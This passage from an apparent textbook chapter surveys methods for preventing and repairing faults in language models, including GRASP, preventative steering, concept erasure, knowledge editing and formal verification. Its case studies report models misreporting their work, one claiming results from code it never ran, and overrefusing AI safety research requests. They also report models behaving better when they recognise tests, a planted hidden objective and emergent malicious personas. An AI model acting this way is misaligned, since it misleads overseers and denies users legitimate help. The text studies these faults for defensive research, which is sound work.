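Some failures appear only after fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model learns both a task and a malicious character from the examples, and that nothing in training pushes it to learn one without the other.

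Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to teach a model a task without reinforcing an unwanted concept, by projecting that concept's direction out of the activations during training. The model can't use the direction to fit the examples, so it has to learn the task in some other way. After training, the engineer stops projecting the direction out. The method requires someone to identify the direction beforehand by interpreting either SAE features or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

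Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the original model may need the direction for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and restricts the changes to the weights:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the strongest single pattern in the change. This pattern is the matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are the change's top singular vectors.
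3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. GRASP relies on the unwanted trait pushing the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. If the task is simple enough to produce the strongest pattern, GRASP will block the model from learning the task.

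The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The data was meant to teach the model to write insecure code, so a high task score means that it learned to do so.

| Training method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation with SAE features | 2.4 | 87.3 |
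| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0 | 92.3 |

In a second test, on a small model trained to give bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 percent. Projecting the direction out only after training cut them to 0.3 percent, but the model then engaged with only 33 percent of medical questions. Removing a trait after training can do more damage than preventing the model from learning it.

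In the third test, which shows a limit of all these methods, an engineer would have done better not to use the training data at all. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP raised it to 0.397. But the quality of the financial advice, scored from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 in the original model to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

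### Steering towards a trait to prevent it

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as flattery or malice. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and calculated them from the same kind of difference between averages. An engineer can subtract the vector when the model runs, as in ordinary steering. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the vector only during fine-tuning.

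Adding a trait's vector to the activations during training can keep the model from learning that trait. The usual explanation, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the vector already moves the activations in the direction needed to fit the training data, so training doesn't have to change the weights to do it, and removing the vector afterward removes the trait.

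Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Another model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Preventative steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately malicious data, and from 91.7 to 33.3 on the most malicious data. Adding a random vector of the same length made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

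The measurements partly support the usual explanation. Without steering, the gradient pushed activations further towards the malicious direction, and with steering it pushed them back. But removing this part of the gradient only weakened the protection, so something else must contribute too.

Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning harmless behavior. In one version of the training data, all the malicious answers were in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4 percent of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8 percent after preventative steering. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. An engineer should therefore check what else the model has failed to learn. Grant and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used prompts instead of vectors during training.

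### Erasing a concept from the weights

Steering offers little protection if other people have the weights, because they can simply turn it off. PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, makes a similar change permanent. Like ASTRA, it edits the neurons' write vectors:

1. Find SAE features for the concept by checking which tokens each feature makes more or less likely. A feature for Harry Potter might promote "Hogwarts".
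2. Use the SAE to split every write vector into features, and select the vectors that contain a lot of the concept.
3. In those vectors, replace the strength of each concept feature with a negative number.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The negative number means that PISCES does more than remove the concept. Whenever an edited neuron is active, it now pushes the model away from the concept.

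The researchers erased 11 concepts from two models and compared PISCES with methods that included MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, ELM and RMU. In Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on questions about the erased concept to 14.3 percent of its original level, about the same as ELM (15.0 percent). On questions about similar subjects, the model kept 84.1 percent of its accuracy with PISCES and 53.9 percent with ELM. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results for PISCES and RMU were too close to tell apart on either measure.

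In Llama, PISCES showed its clearest advantage when the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on text that discussed the concept but didn't contain the answers. Accuracy returned to 93.2 percent of its original level after RMU, but only to 65.4 percent after PISCES. The recovery after PISCES was still large, so the edit must have left much of the knowledge in place. PISCES changes only feed-forward blocks, and attention heads may store some of that knowledge.

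How well PISCES works depends on the quality of the features it uses. It did well on golf and baseball, for which the SAE had clear features, and worse on uranium, for which the SAE lacked them. Editing more features also tended to lower general knowledge scores, probably because the SAE's reconstruction errors add up.

### Correcting the training data

The cause of a failure may be a set of training examples, in which case the engineer can correct or delete them and train again. This requires access to the data, but not a location inside the model. One way to find the examples is to estimate their influence:

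influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the unwanted behaviour, ℓₘ is the model's error on example m, and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. The result estimates how much φ would change if example m counted slightly more in training.

Knowing something about the mechanism can help trace a model's behavior to its training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) measures the influence of training examples on a probe direction or an SAE feature instead of on particular answers. A simplified version using probes did about as well as standard influence estimates and was more than ten times faster. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also uses gradients of activations, and can trace an output to individual phrases in the training data.

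Deleting influential examples may not help much, though. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting the most influential 20 percent of the examples and retraining lowered this only to 40 percent, while deleting the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. The influence estimates identified real differences between examples, but all the remaining examples were bad advice too, and training on just 5 percent of the data produced the full effect. The estimates also worked best on the model that had produced them.

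*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found, in earlier work, that no small set of examples was critical to learning a concept. Deletion is more promising when the bad examples are a minority. Orgad and colleagues cite studies that used influence estimates to find mislabelled examples, and one that trained robots successfully on a third of the original demonstrations. In the doctor failure, the link between doctors and men probably appears in much of the data, so rewriting many examples to make the doctor a woman should work better than deleting a few.

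### Matching the repair to what is known

The table assumes that the engineer has already tested the localisation. Several repairs may suit the same failure.

| What the engineer knows | Repair it supports | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts cause the failure, and that the model can do without them | Remove the parts | Other parts take over, or the parts had other uses |
| A direction that produces the failure | Steer against it or project it out | Good answers change too |
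| Such a direction, and a signal that identifies the bad cases | Conditional steering | The detector misses cases or fires on harmless ones |
| The right output for particular inputs | Closed-form weight edit | The correction doesn't carry over to related inputs |
| Which parts are involved, but not what their weights should be | Train only those parts | Too few parts let the failure through, or similar concepts suffer |
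| The direction of a trait that fine-tuning would teach | Concept ablation or preventative steering during training | The model learns less of the intended task |
| That fine-tuning teaches an unwanted trait, but not its direction | GRASP | The method blocks the task instead of the trait |
| Clear features for a body of knowledge | Erase them from the write vectors | Knowledge survives elsewhere in the model |
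| Which training examples teach the failure | Correct or delete them and retrain | The remaining examples teach the same thing |

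## Checking that the repair holds and does no other damage

A repair removes a specified failure and preserves the model's other behaviour. Better answers on the prompts that used to fail are only weak evidence of a repair, because the model may still fail on similar prompts and may have started to fail on others.

### When a correction is not a repair

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied models that must choose one of four actions before using any tool: call the tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. They corrected wrong choices with conditional steering, using a separate direction for each common kind of mistake and a simple classifier as the detector.

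When a model has four possible actions, steering it away from a wrong one can still lead it to another wrong one. Suppose steering makes a model ask for more details instead of searching for flights. If the user left out the departure city, steering has fixed the mistake. If the user asked for something the tools can't do, the model should have declined, so steering has replaced one mistake with another. If the user had already given every detail, steering has made a correct decision wrong.

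All of this happened in Phi-3.5-mini. The table covers the decisions that the classifier selected for steering:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Right | Right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 wrong decisions and made 52 right ones wrong, a net gain of 55. But those 52 were more than half of the right decisions it was applied to.

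Li and Li therefore accept a change as a repair only if it changes wrong decisions to the right action, spoils few right ones, and does both on enough cases to rule out luck. They turned these criteria into ten conditions and fixed them before opening the test data for three other models. In all three, the chosen direction beat 59 random directions of the same strength, but only Qwen3-8B met every condition. Of the 52 wrong decisions that changed in Qwen3-8B, 38 changed to the right action, compared with 17 of 27 in Gemma-2-9B and 37 of 64 in Qwen3-4B. The shares for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B are also above half, but the samples were too small to exclude a true share of half or less.

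Even the result for Qwen3-8B leaves it uncertain how often steering spoils right decisions. The condition on spoiled decisions counted them as a share of all 211 right decisions, although the classifier selected only six of those for steering. Steering spoiled none of the six, but Li and Li calculate that the true rate for selected right decisions could still be as high as 39 percent.

### Six checks, in order

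Software engineers rerun their old tests after every change to a program, which they call regression testing. An engineer who has repaired the doctor failure can do the same with the model:

1. Unseen cases. Measure D on the prompts set aside at the start, including occupations that played no part in the repair.
2. Rephrasings. Try "the physician" and "Dr Lee", and ask the model to edit a story instead of writing one.
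3. Longer conversations. Introduce the doctor in the tenth message, after several other people. Engineers often fit repairs on short prompts, and the activations at the same word can be quite different in a long conversation.
4. Neighbouring behaviour. Check that "My father is a doctor" still leads to "he", and that the model hasn't begun to call every nurse "he".
5. General ability. Compare scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with those from before the repair.
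6. Further training. Repeat the other checks whenever someone fine-tunes the model again.

It makes sense to test the repair on unseen cases first, because if it fails there, the engineer has to redo it anyway. Most published evidence on the later checks comes from edits to facts that models have learned.

### Facts related to the edited one

If an engineer edits a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for a new team, its answers about his league and country of residence may have to change too, while its answer about who his mother is should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of such cases, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only edits that had worked when the model was asked directly, and only related questions it could answer before the edit. Even so, the average accuracy of ROME, MEMIT and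 an older method, MEND, was between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model.

Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, but much less well to the logical consequences of the edited fact, especially for popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which tend to have more consequences. When a model failed after a ROME edit, it kept its old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of cases. Otherwise it gave a new wrong answer or a non-answer such as "unknown".

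Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 63 percent of the related facts that should have changed, but lost 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit lost the most, 71 percent, despite its protection for existing knowledge. These facts are all closely related to the edited one, so the figures don't mean that an edit destroys most of what a model knows.

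*SUIT* (2025) reports less damage in a smaller test of 100 edits to well-known subjects. After AlphaEdit, models still correctly answered 60 percent of questions about facts that the edit should have left unchanged about the same subject, compared with 22 percent after MEMIT. But all three methods tested scored zero on questions that require combining the edited fact with another, such as "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" after an edit to Prince's siblings.

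Test questions chosen by topic will miss some of the damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that edits can also disturb facts that seem unrelated to the edited one but have similar activations. To look for these, the engineer can compare the edited fact's activations with those of many other facts and add the closest matches to the tests.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

A single ROME edit, which changed China's location to Antarctica, was enough to ruin a model. Benz and colleagues link the damage to the subject being a single token at the very start of the prompt. Similar edits did not cause this damage when the subject was "Sri Lanka", which is several tokens, or "Germany" in the middle of a sentence.

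More often the damage accumulates. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) made series of edits to medical facts and found that MEMIT reduced LLaMA models' scores to zero on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 edits. But in examples from *HiEdit* (2026), which made up to 20,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit and other existing methods often produced garbled text or lost earlier edits. The paper's method, which chooses different layers to edit for different facts, performed better.

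*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effects. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, and each edit distorts them a little more. Filtering out the part of each update that interferes with them substantially reduced the damage.

Performance can also decline after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method whose overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3 percent after 20 edits to 59.2 percent after 40. By contrast, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts in five successive batches by training them on stories and questions. Performance on the earlier batches declined only modestly, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.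 Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but an engineer who makes a series of repairs should rerun the tests for all earlier repairs after each new one.

### Whether a repair survives further training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, 93.2 percent of the edits worked. Training a small set of added weights on commonsense questions lowered this to 50.5 percent, and training all the weights lowered it to 24.4 percent. With MEMIT in GPT-J, training all the weights lowered it only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. If a repair lasts in one model, an engineer can't assume that a similar repair will last in another.

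Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's protection makes its edits fragile. AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite those directions without making the model worse at its other tasks. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that edits in general are fragile because they usually change a few layers using one wording of a fact, whereas a model learns ordinary facts from many different texts and probably spreads them over many layers.

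That paper found that leaving the edited layer out of later training helped preserve edits, but Cheng and colleagues found that training only the other layers erased more edits than training every layer. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to test the repair again after fine-tuning than to rely on freezing the layer.

### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the repaired model passes 300 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't exclude at 95 percent confidence:

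(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million requests. The same formula gives Li and Li's 39 percent for six cases. For larger samples, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The tests have to be independent. Ten stories reworded 30 times each provide much less evidence than 300 different stories, and Sandoval's thousand runs of one prompt amount to a single test.

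The tests must also be a random sample of the requests that the model will receive. Suppose 5 percent of users write in Spanish, the repair doesn't work in Spanish at all, and every test was in English. The model could pass all 300 tests and still fail at least 5 percent of the time. Testing more English prompts would not reveal this. The calculation also doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for a prompt that brings the failure back, because such prompts are not a random sample.

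### Proving a property for every input in a set

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. It proves a statement of this form, where f is the network, X is a precisely defined set of inputs and ψ is the required property:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main technique. The verifier starts with a range for each input number and calculates, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the results. However, these ranges become too wide. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two ranges gives −4 to 4, although the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. A verifier using the wider range could not prove that the sum stays below 3.

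Better methods keep track of how the quantities depend on each other, or split X into smaller sets and check each one. For networks that replace negative values with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so known exact methods take exponentially long in the worst case. Memory is also a limit, because the calculation has to store large matrices in addition to the network's weights.

A verifier can't try every possible text prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of only four tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the verifier needs a set of prompts with some structure to exploit, such as all the sentences that fit a given grammar.

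### Repairs that come with a proof

Provable repair changes a network's weights so that it is guaranteed to meet a specification. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of requiring an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input between 0.5 and 1.5. That range contains infinitely many inputs, but the graph of the network's output is made of straight-line pieces. If both ends of a piece meet the requirement, so does everything between them. The method changes the weights without moving the boundaries between the pieces, so it only has to correct the end points.

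*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied provable repair to BERT and DistilBERT, two fairly small transformers that classify text. Earlier methods with guarantees changed only a transformer's last layer or worked only on small networks. WARP changes the second-to-last layer. It looks for a small change that gives the right label a clear lead on a list of failing examples while preserving the labels on a second list.

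The repaired models were right on every example in both lists. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on examples outside the lists. The "new attacks" are texts altered to fool a classifier.

| Model and task | Ordinary examples, before → after | New attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, positive or negative review | 98.2 → 91.4 | 22.3 → 69.0 |
| BERT, positive or negative review | 98.5 → 92.7 | 23.2 → 64.7 |
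| DistilBERT, does one text imply another? | 99.2 → 83.8 | 37.4 → 44.1 |
| BERT, does one text imply another? | 99.0 → 86.2 | 39.3 → 47.9 |

The repair generalised to some new attacks, but it also damaged ordinary performance, which the guarantee did not cover. When Hsu and colleagues left out the list of labels to preserve, accuracy on ordinary examples fell almost to zero. An engineer using such a method still needs to run the six checks.

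### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used reverse-engineering to shorten proofs of model accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proved an average accuracy of 99.9 percent but took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

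They then found that the attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this explanation, they had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and could bound the rest. This proof took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent. A proof that used more of the explanation took 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70 percent.

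The guarantees get weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained effects in different components might cancel out in practice, but the proof must allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer. More faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. For reasons like this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations.

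### The distance to large language models

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closer to the certificates called for in the proposal to make debugging the goal of interpretability. It proves that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 specified prompts, and that small changes to the final residual stream can't alter the choice. Running the circuit on every prompt could establish the first result, but not the second, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

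Somani had to rebuild the model to make the proof possible, removing its layer normalisation and replacing attention heads in the circuit with short programs. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. On a very similar task, choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and formally verified circuits still work only on small models. Even in these, rounding can change a result, so *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks written by language models, specifies the computer's arithmetic as well as the inputs for which each network is exact.

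No comparable proof is available for a large chatbot in open conversation, but an engineer can check a finite list of prompts completely by running the model on all of them. Combining 400 occupations with 25 sentence patterns gives 10,000 prompts, and calculating D for each would show whether the doctor repair works on those prompts.

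## Cases in which engineers debugged a model from the inside

An exhaustive check like this needs a fault that someone can define exactly in advance, which is rarely possible in working models. Apart from two exercises with planted faults, the cases below began when researchers observed a behaviour and tried to explain it. These cases document debugging, whereas SHIFT and ASTRA demonstrated new repair methods.

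Orgad and colleagues count an interpretability finding as actionable only if it leads people to decisions they would not have made otherwise. If a company traces a fault to a feature, then removes the fault with retraining it would have done anyway, the finding explains the fault but isn't actionable.

### A bird classifier with planted faults

In an early study of how people debug using explanations, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an image classifier for ten species of bird. They told the participants that an intern had built it and left, and asked them to decide whether it was ready to use. The researchers had planted faults through their choice of training photographs. Every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did, so the classifier learned to look for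 the cactus.

Participants could consult maps of the pixels that influenced each answer, and lists of the concepts, such as "cactus" or "water", that the classifier associated with each species. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. The average score was 3.5 bugs, with full credit for a bug only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. For example, the classifier confused female pine grosbeaks, which are yellow, with American goldfinches, so participants suggested putting the females and the red males in separate classes.

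Nobody carried out the corrections. Every participant had the explanations, so the study can't show how many bugs people would have found without them. The explanations described what the classifier responded to in the images, not which of its internal parts produced its answers. The participants' mistakes are still useful to know, because someone reading SAE features could easily make the same ones. They concentrated on wrong answers and often forgot that the classifier could get a species right for a bad reason. Some settled on a theory after seeing very few images. One decided that the classifier was biased towards colour, took other species as confirmation and stopped without working out which colours caused which errors.

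### A planted objective

Anthropic ran a harder exercise of this kind with a language model in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the model that grades answers during training, even where the reward model's preferences were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three worked it out using SAE features, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed; it could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

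The successful teams had both the internal tools and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. A team that finds the telltale documents in the data hardly needs a feature to confirm them. The exercise also tested only diagnosis, since no team had to remove the objective.

### Faults that Anthropic traced in Claude

Anthropic's system cards, which cover the abilities and risks of its new models, describe investigations of unplanned faults. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has several examples. The investigators used SAE features, attribution graphs and "activation oracles", which are versions of the model fine-tuned to describe its activations in words.

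In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose right answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the investigators wondered whether the model was lying. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it reported the tool's result, the route through the network that drew on this earlier calculation was stronger than the route that drew on the tool's output. Features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written "491". Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive, but then recognised that its report was misleading.

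That diagnosis could change how an engineer tries to fix the model. Training the model not to lie might do little if the problem is that it copies the wrong number, but training it on examples that honestly report surprising tool results would address that problem directly. However, Anthropic reports neither a fix nor an experiment that blocked one of the two routes, so the graph remains a well-supported hypothesis.

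A second fault was that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The model replied in Russian to one prompt from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. An activation oracle and an SAE feature both indicated that the model had taken the writer for a Russian speaker within the first few words. The investigators found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, long before the model wrote anything in that language. But they had chosen all five because the switch happened. To test whether the guess about the user causes the switch, they would also need transcripts in which the model made such a guess and still answered in English, or an intervention that removed the guess.

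Refusals are the one fault in this group that clearly improved. Earlier Claude models had refused about 60 percent of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent. The internal analysis, though, looked at a refusal by Opus 4.6. A user had asked for help making test prompts look more realistic, and features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the prompt. This supported the investigators' existing belief, based on the wording of refused requests, that the model mistook them for attempts at misuse. It also eased a worry that the model's odd justification concealed its real reason for refusing. Anthropic doesn't say that the analysis helped reduce refusals.

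One fault appeared only during training. On a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated the right answer, 24, and then wrote 48, at one point blaming a demon. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so the model had received higher rewards for writing it. An attribution graph traced the final answer back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, and an activation oracle described 48 as the standard answer. This evidence confirmed that the model had memorised the wrong label. The natural repair is to correct the label, though someone could also have found the error by solving the problem.

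Monitoring features across many transcripts may be more useful to an engineer than explaining a single transcript. Features that represent awareness of being tested were active for relevant reasons in about one in a thousand reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from broken exercises, including one that required the model to use an empty database and another that asked it to prove a false theorem. The model usually also wrote that it suspected a test, so a text search might have caught many of the same cases.

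A model's awareness of being tested also affects how far engineers can trust a test of a repair. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 against one direction associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour in automated audits rose moderately, while steering with random directions had much smaller effects. Some of the model's good behaviour in those audits may therefore have depended on recognising them as tests.

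By September 2026 Anthropic was searching transcripts for such discrepancies automatically. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It used a natural language autoencoder, the tool that had described the coming rhyme on "rabbit", to find places where the description of the model's activations differed from what the model wrote. In one transcript the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, producing two versions. It reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

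The model had no tool for running code, so the claim was already known to be false. The descriptions suggest that the model also represented it as false, which makes confusion about what had happened in the session less likely. But such descriptions can contain invented details, as the first tests of the method showed, and Anthropic reports no intervention to confirm this interpretation. The activations also came from an early version of the model. As with the faults in Opus 4.6, the published result is a diagnosis.

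### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment went further by testing the diagnosis through steering and removing the fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The models became malicious on other subjects as well. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

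The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the model. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose average activation had risen. They steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, named the "toxic persona" feature, activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and subtracting it suppressed such responses in the fine-tuned models.

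Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a nasty character because that character makes bad advice more likely, and the model then shows the character's other traits too. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on SAEs. When they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, they sometimes found references to taking on a "bad boy" persona in the models' written reasoning.

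The fine-tuning that removed the fault did not use the toxic persona feature, and an engineer could have tried it without knowing the feature existed. The researchers took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so good examples from an unrelated subject seem to have reduced the broader misalignment more than the insecure coding that led to it.

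The feature may be more useful as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activation rose noticeably at only 5 percent bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways. It separated all the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones, but this is partly circular, because the researchers had ranked features by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. The warning also might not work for a fault that nobody had described yet. When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had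 to recognise it.

The original search considered only features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines those that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and it resembles ChatGPT's usual tone of clear, practical advice. Restoring it by steering brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested. Suppressing such features in the original model mostly did little to make it malicious, so OpenAI describes them as protective and the toxic persona as an active driver of misalignment. The assistant feature seems to be the cleaner steering target, and an engineer who looked only for features to switch off would have missed it.

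Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has two drawbacks. It requires a well-behaved earlier version, and the features that change the most need not be the ones that cause the failure. In a second study that month, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided both by using the gradient shortcut on a single model. They sampled a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they estimated how much worse the model would predict an answer if the feature's direction were held at its average:

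estimated rise in error = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's error on that answer. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The final score is the score for the bad answer minus the score for the good answer, averaged over tokens and prompts.

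They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the method's top 100 features included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 features whose activation changed most. The same feature ranked first both times. It activates on heated political argument, and steering with it produces provocative and extreme text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't expect two such different faults to share a feature. It may be a common cause, but steering with a feature that makes everything more extreme could also push a model into many kinds of bad answer. It would be worth checking how much each fault depends on the feature in normal use. They used steering to test the features and report no lasting repair.

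Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar features in four models with public weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that steering with single features could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters come from ordinary training text. Such stories are so common, however, that the finding gives engineers little they could practically remove from the training data.

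### Agents that ask needless questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) followed a failure from a complaint to a change in the model's weights. Their agents received a one-line task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items, and had to reply with either an action or a question. If only one item fitted, a question was a failure. Each scenario had a twin with the same instruction but different items, which made the request ambiguous and a question appropriate. A fixed rule stood in for a human supervisor and marked the needless questions. An independent person who judged a sample of the replies agreed closely with the rule's judgments.

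The researchers had first meant to study a different failure. In 45 to 67 percent of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the text the agent received at the second step and found that it didn't include the agent's own first question. Adding the question eliminated the failure in both models they retested. Searching the network would not have led to such a simple fix, and training the model never to ask twice would have stopped it from asking a second question when one was sensible.

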